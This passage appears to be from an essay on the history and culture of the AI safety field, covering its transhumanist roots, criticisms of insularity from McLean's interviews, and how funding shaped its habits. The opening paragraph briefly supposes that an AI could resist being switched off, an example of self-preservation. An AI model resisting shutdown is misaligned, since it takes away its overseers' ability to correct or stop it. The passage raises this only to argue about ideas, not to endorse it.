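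Even a correct account of where an idea came from does not show whether it is true. Some transhumanists had ugly opinions about human improvement, but an AI could still resist being switched off. The history matters more for questions of value, such as what a good future would look like. A group that recruits mainly from one movement may easily mistake its own hopes for everybody's, which was a problem for anyone planning to give an AI the goals of "humanity".

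One complaint about insularity applies to the critics too. Both papers appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix they collected papers that had struggled to get published, and the contributors then reviewed each other's work. Earlier reviewers had found some of these papers too negative or too general. The editors thought computer scientists were discouraging criticism of their own community. That is possible, but the Singularity Institute's supporters said similar things about academics in 2011.

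### Criticism from inside the field

Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that AI safety was too insular. Two said it had been too quick to dismiss people who study present harms from AI, such as racism. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that both groups want independent audits and safety tests before a company releases a model. AlgorithmWatch, which is outside the field, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects when AGI and superintelligence dominate a debate about models that already need rules.

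Other interviewees wanted more contact with universities or complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Gillian Hadfield thought many researchers misunderstood human values because they did not consult social scientists. In her view, they assume everyone shares a fixed list of values, whereas norms change as people respond to one another. Her example was the signs telling people to wear masks, which stayed up after the pandemic rules had lapsed and which everybody knew to ignore.

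Elmore suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate. She remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than before. If so, some members valued the field's small size for its own sake, and growth would not make them less insular.

Four interviewees thought people deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano. Nine thought the community relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical research, because researchers then had no highly capable general models to experiment on. That was a good reason to work on theory in 2008, but a weaker reason to be confident in the results.

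McLean's interviews are useful but limited. All the participants took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. McLean chose them partly for their varied opinions and did not ask all of them about every topic, so eight out of 17 does not mean that the other nine disagreed. Many participants criticised MIRI, but none of the several MIRI staff McLean invited was available. Still, people have little reason to invent faults in their own field, and the participants' complaints overlap with those of Ahmed and her colleagues, who are much less sympathetic to the field.

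### Other causes

Transhumanism explains why these people knew each other and already argued online, but not why they published so differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came from the Extropian list, but Bostrom wrote for journals and Yudkowsky for a blog.

Bay Area technology culture better explains some of the secrecy and the shared houses. Soares compared MIRI's closed research to start-ups that work in "stealth mode", and said many founders had found that it greatly helped them concentrate. But Yudkowsky ran the Institute and a mailing list from the Atlanta area before the Institute moved west in 2005. Personal trust also mattered in Oxford, where Bostrom and Sandberg shared Parfit's house. California therefore probably strengthened habits that had begun elsewhere.

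Funders' preferences had a clearer effect. The Singularity Institute's private donors didn't require journal papers, and its staff published few. FHI's academic funders wanted papers on recognised subjects, and FHI produced them. When FHI had more unrestricted money, it moved towards the questions its members cared about most. Sandberg concludes that the duration and flexibility of funding matter more than the amount. Flexible long-term funding lets a group pursue unusual research, but it also lets bad habits persist, because nobody outside the group can insist on a change.

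The growth in funding after 2014 probably determined which habits lasted. According to Transformer, American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turned to donors who already feared AI. Some of those donors also paid to train new researchers, who learned from the people already in the field. The field grew several hundredfold but kept much of the social structure of a small one, when it could have become more like other sciences, with government grants and ordinary peer review.

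That may now be changing. Saphra says that AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have many students. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Most of these applicants cannot already be friends with someone in the field, so the people choosing them will have to judge them in other ways.
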